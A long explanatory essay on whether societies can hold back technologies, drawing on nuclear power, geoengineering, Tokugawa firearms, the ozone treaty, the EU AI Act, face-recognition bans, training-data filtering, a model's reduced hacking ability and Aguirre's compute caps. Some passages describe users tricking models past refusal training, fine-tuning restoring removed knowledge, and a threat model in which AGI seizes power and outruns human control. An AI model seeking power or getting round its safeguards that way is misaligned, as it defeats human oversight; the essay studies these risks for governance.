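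Heninger estimates what the United States gave up by assuming that under different rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Moving a fifth of the country's supply, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. The result depends heavily on the assumed $20. The German figures are firmer, because economists studied the actual closures. Shutting half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution caused about 1,100 more early deaths. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth $0.2 billion a year.

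In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is quicker than waiting for some of them to catch it. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) says that ethical concerns have slowed the use of these trials but not prevented it, since researchers have used them for dozens of diseases. Heninger estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines a few months sooner and saved at least hundreds of thousands of lives. British researchers infected their first volunteers with the coronavirus about a year into the pandemic.

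Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws several lessons from the three studies:

- Social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when they support rules that somebody can enforce.
- Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, as Crutzen's effect on geoengineering research suggests.
- Preventing people from using a technology also slows its improvement. Reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until they stopped building many.
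- Regulators have lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something harmful but hardly ever for blocking something good.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to society, but Pfizer might have sold roughly the same number of doses. The temptation in these cases could therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and if so, the companies showed little restraint, because they could never have collected most of the benefit they passed up.

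AI companies expect to collect much of the value AI creates. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that this makes strict rules harder to pass than they were for nuclear power, because a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later.

Two of the three refusals have also weakened since Heninger described them in March 2023. Even a genuine refusal can end when doing without the technology becomes harder. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for outdoor geoengineering experiments, and Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) observes that people increasingly present the technology as an emergency remedy. Heinberg, a critic of nuclear power, acknowledges in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End* (2026) that far more Americans approve of developing it than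 did a decade or two ago. He adds that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has left world leaders desperate for alternatives to oil.

### Why a list of successes gives no success rate

Many of the cases on Maas's list may be ordinary failures. He includes the flying shuttle, a simple device that sped up weaving but wasn't introduced until 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. That delay wasn't a refusal if nobody had thought of the device. Maas also writes that the United States abandoned Project West Ford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. In fact, the needles went up in 1963 and worked. Astronomers had objected to them, but communications satellites soon did the job better, so the project would probably have ended anyway.

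Electric cars are harder to classify. They sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. But batteries at the time held little energy, which would have hurt sales whatever buyers thought about masculinity. The two causes are difficult to separate, because higher sales might have paid for better batteries.

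Careful research could remove the doubtful cases, but the list would still not show how often restraint works. If all 160 cases were real successes, the success rate would be 80 percent if people had tried to hold back 200 technologies, but only 1 percent if they had tried to hold back 16,000. The list would be the same at either rate, because the people compiling it were looking for restraint.

Strict rules for choosing cases don't solve this by themselves. To study why organisations drop AI systems, Chappidi and Singh searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and left out systems that their owners eventually brought back. Excluding those systems is sensible for that question, but it means the study can't show how often organisations change their minds.

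One defense of these surveys is that a single good case refutes the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable. Heninger uses the geoengineering case this way, to suggest that human-level AI could be feasible and still not be built. This is a fair argument against inevitability, but it is little help in estimating how likely restraint is.

Maas also argues that the lists of restrained technologies are probably too short, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than machines that were never built. He is probably right, but failed attempts at restraint are forgotten too, such as petitions against machines that everybody was using ten years later.

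Nuclear weapons come closest to giving a real success rate for restraint, because historians have tried to count both the programmes that went ahead and those that didn't. Maas puts the number of programmes that countries considered or began at 31 to 38, and most ended without a bomb. Even this rate depends on how seriously a government must have considered a bomb for its case to count, and it applies to only one technology.

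### The guns Japan did not give up

Maas's essay also lists "a 250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban". The Tokugawa shoguns were Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1867, and the story that Japan gave up guns under them is one of the most famous accounts of a country renouncing a technology.

The story of Japan giving up guns became famous through *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Japanese armies had adopted guns enthusiastically in the sixteenth century. In Perrin's account, the country went back to the sword after 1637 for over 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". In a passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation, Perrin offered Japan as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Some readers had doubts from the start about what the story proved. Watt (1979), in *A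 Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the book but could not see how the episode supported Perrin's claim that a country can prosper without economic growth.

Japanese historians have since shown that much of the story is wrong. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their work. In 1588, before the Tokugawa came to power, the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. But the order was mainly meant to stop villagers carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class, and officials made no serious effort to collect guns. One record of confiscations from Kaga province lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns.

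Villagers continued to own guns under the Tokugawa, largely to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase during the period when Perrin says the Japanese were turning away from guns. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors had 200.

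The government did tightly control gun-making, though, and production at Sakai, one of the main centres, fell from nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 to a small fraction of that by the end of the century. Long years of peace had left armies with little use for new guns. Villagers had plenty of guns but seldom used them in protests. This looks more like accepting guns for shooting boar but not people than like giving up the gun. The example is more modest than Perrin's, but it may be more relevant to people who want to restrict some uses of a technology and keep others.

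The story spread because it suited people on both sides of the gun-control debate. Enomoto cites supporters of gun control who took it as evidence that strict laws work, and an American gun-rights advocate who said such laws had worked in Japan only because it was a dictatorship. Historians writing in Japanese had been correcting Perrin since the 1980s, and Howell did so in English in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), 13 years before Maas's essay. One bad entry doesn't discredit a list of 160, but this was among the best-known entries, and probably few of the others have had as many specialists checking them.

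### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Researchers who doubt that restraint works can also choose their examples. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether regulation could stop AI from making the world economy grow by 30 percent a year or more. They looked for precedents with similarly large economic gains, and the closest they found were the machines of the Industrial Revolution and some of the first farming technologies.

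From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its new machines to itself by banning their export and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and skilled workers still left. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped to build a successful spinning mill in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and dropped the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

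Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that Britain failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology, and that technologies with major economic gains are hard to restrict. They accept that rules could delay AI's effects, and think limits on the largest training runs could be enforced for some time. But they think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth for decades, because the incentive to evade the rules would be strong and training would keep getting cheaper.

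The size of the incentive is a serious point, and none of the cases AI Impacts studied is really enough to rebut it. But Britain was using the machines heavily itself while trying to keep them from rivals who had strong reasons to want them. That makes the ban a good precedent for export controls on chips and a weaker one for an agreement in which countries give something up together. Foreign mill owners also had little reason to think that a spinning machine might be disastrous for them. A government that thought a powerful AI system might be disastrous for it would be less eager to smuggle one in.

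### The ozone treaty

AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) among the cases it has not investigated. They cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer protects living things from ultraviolet light.

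The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries only to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Members then tightened it several times, requiring industrial countries to stop production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exceptions. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

Substitutes made this much easier. People could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, and CFC makers could sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest maker, had resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to cut those too. The treaty is therefore good evidence that countries will give up a profitable product when they can get nearly the same benefits another way, but much weaker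 evidence that they would give up the benefits.

The exemptions were narrow and most were temporary. Companies could keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers, for example, until other propellants were ready. Chemicals that a factory uses up in making something else don't count towards the limits, so some production of ozone-destroying substances is still legal, and inspectors have to check that the factory does use them up.

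The treaty also made it costly to stay outside. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later had to stop selling to them. The restrictions extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. From the early 1990s, members also paid into a fund that helped poorer countries switch away from CFCs.

In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported evidence of large-scale cheating. Air samples from around the world showed that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The scientists calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam manufacturers in China who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another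 team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions fell sharply that year.

Scientists caught the cheating because CFC-11 escapes into the air, stays there for decades and has no natural source. They still needed several years to notice, and they could locate much of it only because monitoring stations were downwind. Training an AI model releases no such chemical. Inspectors could look for large data centres by their size and electricity use, but Korzekwa points out that it may be hard to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

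The treaty could also work despite some cheating, since a few years of extra CFC-11 only slightly delay the recovery of the ozone layer. Korzekwa worries that a single powerful AI system might put the whole world at risk, in which case even a rule that worked as well as the ozone treaty would not be enough.

### Borrowing from nuclear history

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. These works cover the first years after the discovery of fission, military strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

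Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons can point to many differences. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is largely software, it changes quickly, and private companies do most of the development. Governments also don't agree about its dangers the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can be useful in three ways that don't depend on close similarity.

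Historical cases give researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rival countries might behave, including where AI rivals would behave differently. The cases also provide warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. One work in the review infers that an AI agreement that preserved one country's lead would look equally unfair to its rivals.

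The third use is to widen the range of proposals that people take seriously. Governments once discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so suggesting the same for AI isn't absurd. But they never handed the work over. The precedent makes such a proposal easier to discuss, but no more likely to succeed.

The review also has a selection problem. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. Researchers who thought the comparison worthless would rarely have written work that qualified. The review is therefore a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, but it is weak evidence about whether they should use it.

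Several of the 43 works recommend controlling AI chips much as inspectors control enriched uranium. In one, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. In another, Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips but identify limits to the comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. And once somebody releases a trained model's weights, other people can copy them without repeating the training, whereas someone who steals enriched uranium has only the amount they stole.

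## Restricting particular uses and abilities of AI while general models stay legal

A limit on chips affects every AI system trained on them, including harmless ones. People who object to only some of what AI can do have more selective options. Lawmakers can forbid particular uses, as the European Union and several American cities have done, and developers can try to remove a dangerous ability from a model before releasing it.

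### Practices banned by the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates many kinds of AI but bans only a short list of practices outright. The list is in Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause them significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm;
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of the score;
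- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a face recognition database;
- reading people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public places from live biometric data for police purposes, with some exceptions.

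Most of these lines depend on how the software is used, so the same software can be legal for one use and illegal for another. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its staff's. The ban on reading emotions covers only biometric data, so an employer who asks a chatbot to look for resentment in staff emails isn't breaking it, but might still be breaking data protection law. The Act puts extra duties on the makers of general models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it lets them build the models.

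The ban on live identification has the longest list of exceptions. A country can let its police use it to find victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency the police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. The ban doesn't apply if police run recorded footage through the same software later. They then only have to follow the Act's less strict rules for high-risk systems.

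Hungary tested that distinction almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify people who went anyway. Rights groups argued that this would break Article 5, since attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes covered by the exceptions. But Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute for matching, and it was debatable whether that counts as "live". A huge crowd marched in June, and the police then announced that they would not penalise those who attended, which left the dispute unresolved.

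Companies that break Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators could not impose these fines until August 2025, and several governments were late in naming the authorities to impose them. No regulator announced a fine in Article 5's first year. Fines may have little effect on companies outside Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built its face recognition service from billions of pictures on the web, a practice the fifth ban describes. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million under older privacy law in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

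In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add another ban, on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that makes child sexual abuse material. Earlier that year, users of the chatbot Grok had made large numbers of such images from photographs of real women. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers tools made for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it. It is closer to a restriction on capabilities than the rest of Article 5, because the maker of a general image generator can violate it before any customer misuses the product.

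### Face recognition in American cities

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. The ordinance covered all city departments and also forbade them to use information others had obtained with the technology. Private businesses and federal agencies at the airport could still use it. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and more than a dozen other places passed bans over the next two years. Portland, Oregon, went furthest by also forbidding shops, hotels and other private businesses to use face recognition on the public.

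San Francisco's facial recognition ordinance made many city employees' iPhones illegal because the phones could unlock by recognising the owner's face. Within months, the city's supervisors amended the ordinance to let departments keep such devices as long as nobody used that feature.

Some of the bans didn't last. Virginia effectively stopped local police from using face recognition in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 but let police use it to investigate violent crimes from the summer of 2022. Violent crime had risen in the meantime, which made it hard for politicians to defend denying detectives a tool for catching murderers. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired after three years.

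Police also found ways round the bans that remained. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them since the ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had got results from a neighbouring department at least 13 times. A San Francisco police spokesman said those requests broke the ordinance and the department had not authorised them. Such evasion is very easy, since an officer only has to email a photograph. Boston's ordinance explicitly allows police to use a match that another agency has made, provided they didn't ask for it.

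These numbers are small, though, even if the true ones are several times larger. New York's police, who had no ban, received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019. New York has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, so at a similar rate San Francisco's police would have made roughly a thousand searches a year. The ban probably prevented most of the searches they would otherwise have made.

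The evasion in New Orleans was more serious. From early 2023 a private non-profit, Project NOLA, ran live face recognition on a network of more than 200 cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones when it spotted a wanted person. The city's relaxed rule allowed searches for particular suspects in violent crimes but not general surveillance. The ordinance was written for the police department's own searches, but Project NOLA owned the cameras and did the searching. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before The Washington Post revealed the arrangement.

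### Three ways to remove an ability

A developer can avoid relying on users' good behaviour by making a model that can't, or won't, do the dangerous thing.

The most familiar method is refusal training, in which the developer trains a model to decline dangerous requests after its main training. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, distinguishes whether a model has such knowledge from whether it will reveal it. Users have repeatedly tricked models into answering. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, adds that suppressing knowledge this way is only plausible where people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. A company that hosts its own model can check the messages going in and out, but it can't do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download,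 run and modify.

Unlearning also comes after the main training, but it is meant to damage the knowledge itself. The developer adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on a chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. In practice this tends to hide the knowledge more than destroy it. Fine-tuning (a little more training on a finished model) has consistently brought it back within a few hundred steps.

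Data filtering starts earlier. The developer removes documents about the dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. One model got all the text, while others got text without documents related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. That was about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training, many of them presumably harmless. A gentler version used a small AI model to keep some of the harmless ones in the final stage. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

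O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless biology that stands in for the dangerous kind. They didn't test whether anyone could make a weapon. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as badly as chance. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

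The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, the filtered models had improved but were still well behind the unfiltered one. This resistance was more than ten times what earlier methods had achieved. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best rival method but had no effect on the filtered models.

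Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That overstates the result, because the models did learn something from the fine-tuning, which took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The paper is more careful, accepting that anyone able to do a hundred steps of fine-tuning could probably do thousands, and suggesting that collecting good documents to train on would be harder. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless stand-in datasets and tests.

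The filtered models also did well when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Another method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, did stop models from using supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

### Does the ability come back?

Later research has found ways to make filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text and also pushed a model away from medical knowledge during its main training. An attacker could still train a version with a billion weights to catch up with an unfiltered model, but would need more than 20 times as much medical text as for a model that had only been filtered.

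Filtering can also be applied to narrow systems, some of which have dangerous abilities too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. This is encouraging for safety, because larger models are usually more worrying, but it also weakens abilities that a vaccine designer would want.

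Data filters inevitably remove some good material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents removes too much, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead. Removing too little is also a problem, and a capable enough model might use ordinary chemistry or biology to work out some of what was removed.

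Kyle O'Brien has since become less optimistic, writing in an autumn forum post that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that *Deep Ignorance* may have painted "a too rosy picture" (O'Brien, 2026). The paper had argued that someone who could find the right documents to give a model could read them directly, so the model would add little. That argument was more convincing when models mainly answered questions. O'Brien can write code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Someone who had the documents but not the time or skill to use them might gain just as much.

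### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large general model, and published its weights the following month. To make the model less useful to criminals, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training but kept general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

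Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal, which developers rarely do. The scores below are the share of tasks each model solved in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 percent |
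| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 percent |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Its score was 47.7 points higher, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain there would have been without the removal.

Much of that hacking ability probably came from getting better at programming. To exploit a flaw in a program, someone has to read the code, work out what it does in unusual conditions, and keep trying things until one works. A good programmer does nearly the same when fixing the flaw. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security material in its general training data and practice tasks, and removed that material from both. It kept the ordinary coding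 tasks, which are a large part of what customers pay for. Some security material may also have slipped through the filter.

The removal also came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it inherited K3's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered the data for that stage, but Moonshot would have had to train a new model from the beginning to do the same. Even that might have worked less well for hacking than for biology. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a skill like debugging appears throughout the training data.

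Moonshot may not have wanted a much lower score. Its stated aim was to stay behind the most capable models, and by its own test K3.1 Pro was also behind DeepSeek's model. A limit of this kind rises whenever a competitor releases something better, regardless of how much damage a hacker could do with the model. The old American limit on computer exports rose in much the same way as office computers got faster.

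The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match a model that Anthropic had released in June on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In July the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and K3.1 Pro fits that estimate. If the removal held Kimi back, the effect was too small to put it outside that range.

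Governments are starting to restrict this ability too. In mid-October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. A specialised hacking tool would be easy to classify under such a rule, but a general model that writes excellent code and can also find flaws would be much harder. Banning the export of such a model would also keep its coding ability from foreign users.

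Sarah Edwards, a British member of Parliament, asked at a hearing that month why developers need to train models "on everything in the world entirely", and suggested that public services could use models built for specific tasks. A model for scheduling hospital appointments wouldn't need to be able to program, and without that skill it would probably be bad at hacking. Moonshot had a harder task, because it was trying to sell a model that was expert at programming but couldn't hack.

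### Keeping cryptographic findings secret

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so they can let some people use an ability and withhold it from everyone else. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but said it would at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

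On 5 December the two companies applied similar restrictions to cryptography. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government, and announced that they:

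- had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
- would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries;
- were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They did not promise to stop looking for weaknesses. They argued that testing a model before its release shows what it can do and gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

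Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two new attacks, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic probably disclosed less in December because people were relying on the cryptography in question.

The new safeguards will have to distinguish an attacker from a cryptographer who is testing a system to improve it, and the two may ask for identical help. A similar problem arose in AI research, where the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model flagged some of O'Brien's work on making training run more efficiently, although the research was about safety. It makes sense for the companies to accept many false alarms, because a false alarm delays a researcher, while a missed attack on widely used cryptography could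 expose a great many people.

The government knows what the companies reported, but the public can't check who has seen the findings or how well the safeguards work. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs", so someone else may find the same weaknesses.

Still, this secret only has to last until banks, governments and everyone else have moved to the new standards, which the National Security Agency is now urging them to do. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Other organisations may take much longer, and changing the cryptography won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

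## Aguirre's proposal to keep narrow AI and close off general systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would stop companies from building the most powerful general models at all, whereas Moonshot tried to remove one dangerous ability from a general model and leave the rest. He runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Aguirre (2024) proposed hard limits on the computation that goes into AI in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an essay he later expanded into *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that people can refuse superhuman general AI and still get nearly everything they want from AI.

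### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre rates AI systems on the three properties in his definition of AGI. An autonomous system carries out long or consequential tasks with little human supervision. A general one can do many kinds of task and learn new ones. An intelligent one matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is also general, across a broad range of tasks.

He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three. Companies and governments would hand such a system more and more decisions, because those that held back would fall behind. The system might also take power for itself, since power helps with almost any goal. And it could design better versions of itself, leading to a superintelligence that people could not control.

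The last step, from AGI to superintelligence, is the least certain. Aguirre accepts that this progression "is not a law of nature", and that people might prevent it if AGI stayed in a few hands and its owners felt no pressure to race. He doesn't expect this to happen under present conditions.

A system that lacks one of the properties is easier to manage. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but can't do anything else. A general system that only answers questions leaves people to decide whether to act on the answers. The systems Aguirre would keep, which he calls "Tool AI", include many general ones. He concedes that the properties are hard to separate, since greatly increasing one tends to increase the others.

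### Caps, liability and licences

The latest version of the proposal has two hard limits. The total computation behind any AI output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working together would reach the speed limit.

The first limit covers more than the main training run. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the large model's training counts too. This closes an obvious loophole, but the accounting could become unmanageable. The count is meant to go back through every AI system that contributed material, stopping only where a human has significantly changed that material. A lot of text on the web now comes from AI models, and no auditor could trace which ones.

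The speed limit is meant to keep the most powerful systems from working much faster than people can follow. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model needed around 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match a competent person's pace on some reasoning puzzles. The limit would hold a system that needs that much computation to roughly human speed. But GPT-4 needed only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ to keep up with human reading and writing, so an efficient system could stay within the limit and still be thousands of times faster than a person.

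Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP because it was more than anyone had yet used to train a model. In 2024 he had written that 10²⁵ "may signify the threshold between human-competitive and super-human capability", so the cap is a hundred times the level he first singled out. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the cap, in 2025. An international agency could lower the cap as methods improved, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

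Below the caps, Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. Someone harmed by a product usually has to prove that someone else was at fault. Aguirre wants strict liability, which requires no such proof, for systems strong in all three properties. The law already applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or by using no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

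Legislators could change liability faster than they could set up a regulator, and the threat might persuade companies not to build AGI. But courts award damages after the harm, and Aguirre agrees that this is the wrong way to prevent a catastrophe. He therefore also proposes licences:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
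| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| Above either computing cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. In principle, a company could get a licence for AGI that stayed under the caps. But nobody yet knows how to give the guarantee, so the licence requirement would work as a ban until somebody worked out how.

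### Four systems put to the test

Aguirre classifies some existing systems himself, and his definitions suggest answers for others.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Self-driving taxi | Strong | Weak | Probably strong |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong in some fields, weak in others |

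Under Aguirre's proposal, AlphaFold's makers could train it freely because it is strong in only one of the three rated properties. But a narrow, passive system can still be dangerous if its subject is dangerous. In a footnote, Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules than its three ratings would require.

Aguirre rates self-driving cars as autonomous but not general, and would leave them under existing road-safety regulation. But a car that drives as well as an expert would also be strong in intelligence, which would put it in the stricter group for systems strong in two of these properties. It is also debatable whether the car is narrow, because reliable driving takes a lot of general knowledge about the world. Researchers at the taxi company Waymo, for example, have built an experimental driving system on top of Google's general model Gemini.

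Aguirre doesn't rate GPT-4, a general system, as expert-level, but he does rate o3 that way. By his classification, chatbots moved up a group within about two years.

The coding agent is the hardest to classify. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written early in 2026, Todd judged that the best models were at expert level on coding tasks lasting several hours and on scientific questions with known answers, but still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Models have improved since then, but whether an agent is expert "across a broad range of tasks" still depends on which tasks the regulator lists.

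Developers also often sell the same model as a chatbot and as a coding agent. They make the agent by connecting the model to tools and letting it work through many steps. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it so. Taken literally, this definition groups the leading chatbots with the agents, and companies might need permission to train the next ones. So although Aguirre encourages companies to keep building general tools, his proposal is now much more restrictive than that suggests.

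### Compute as a stand-in for ability

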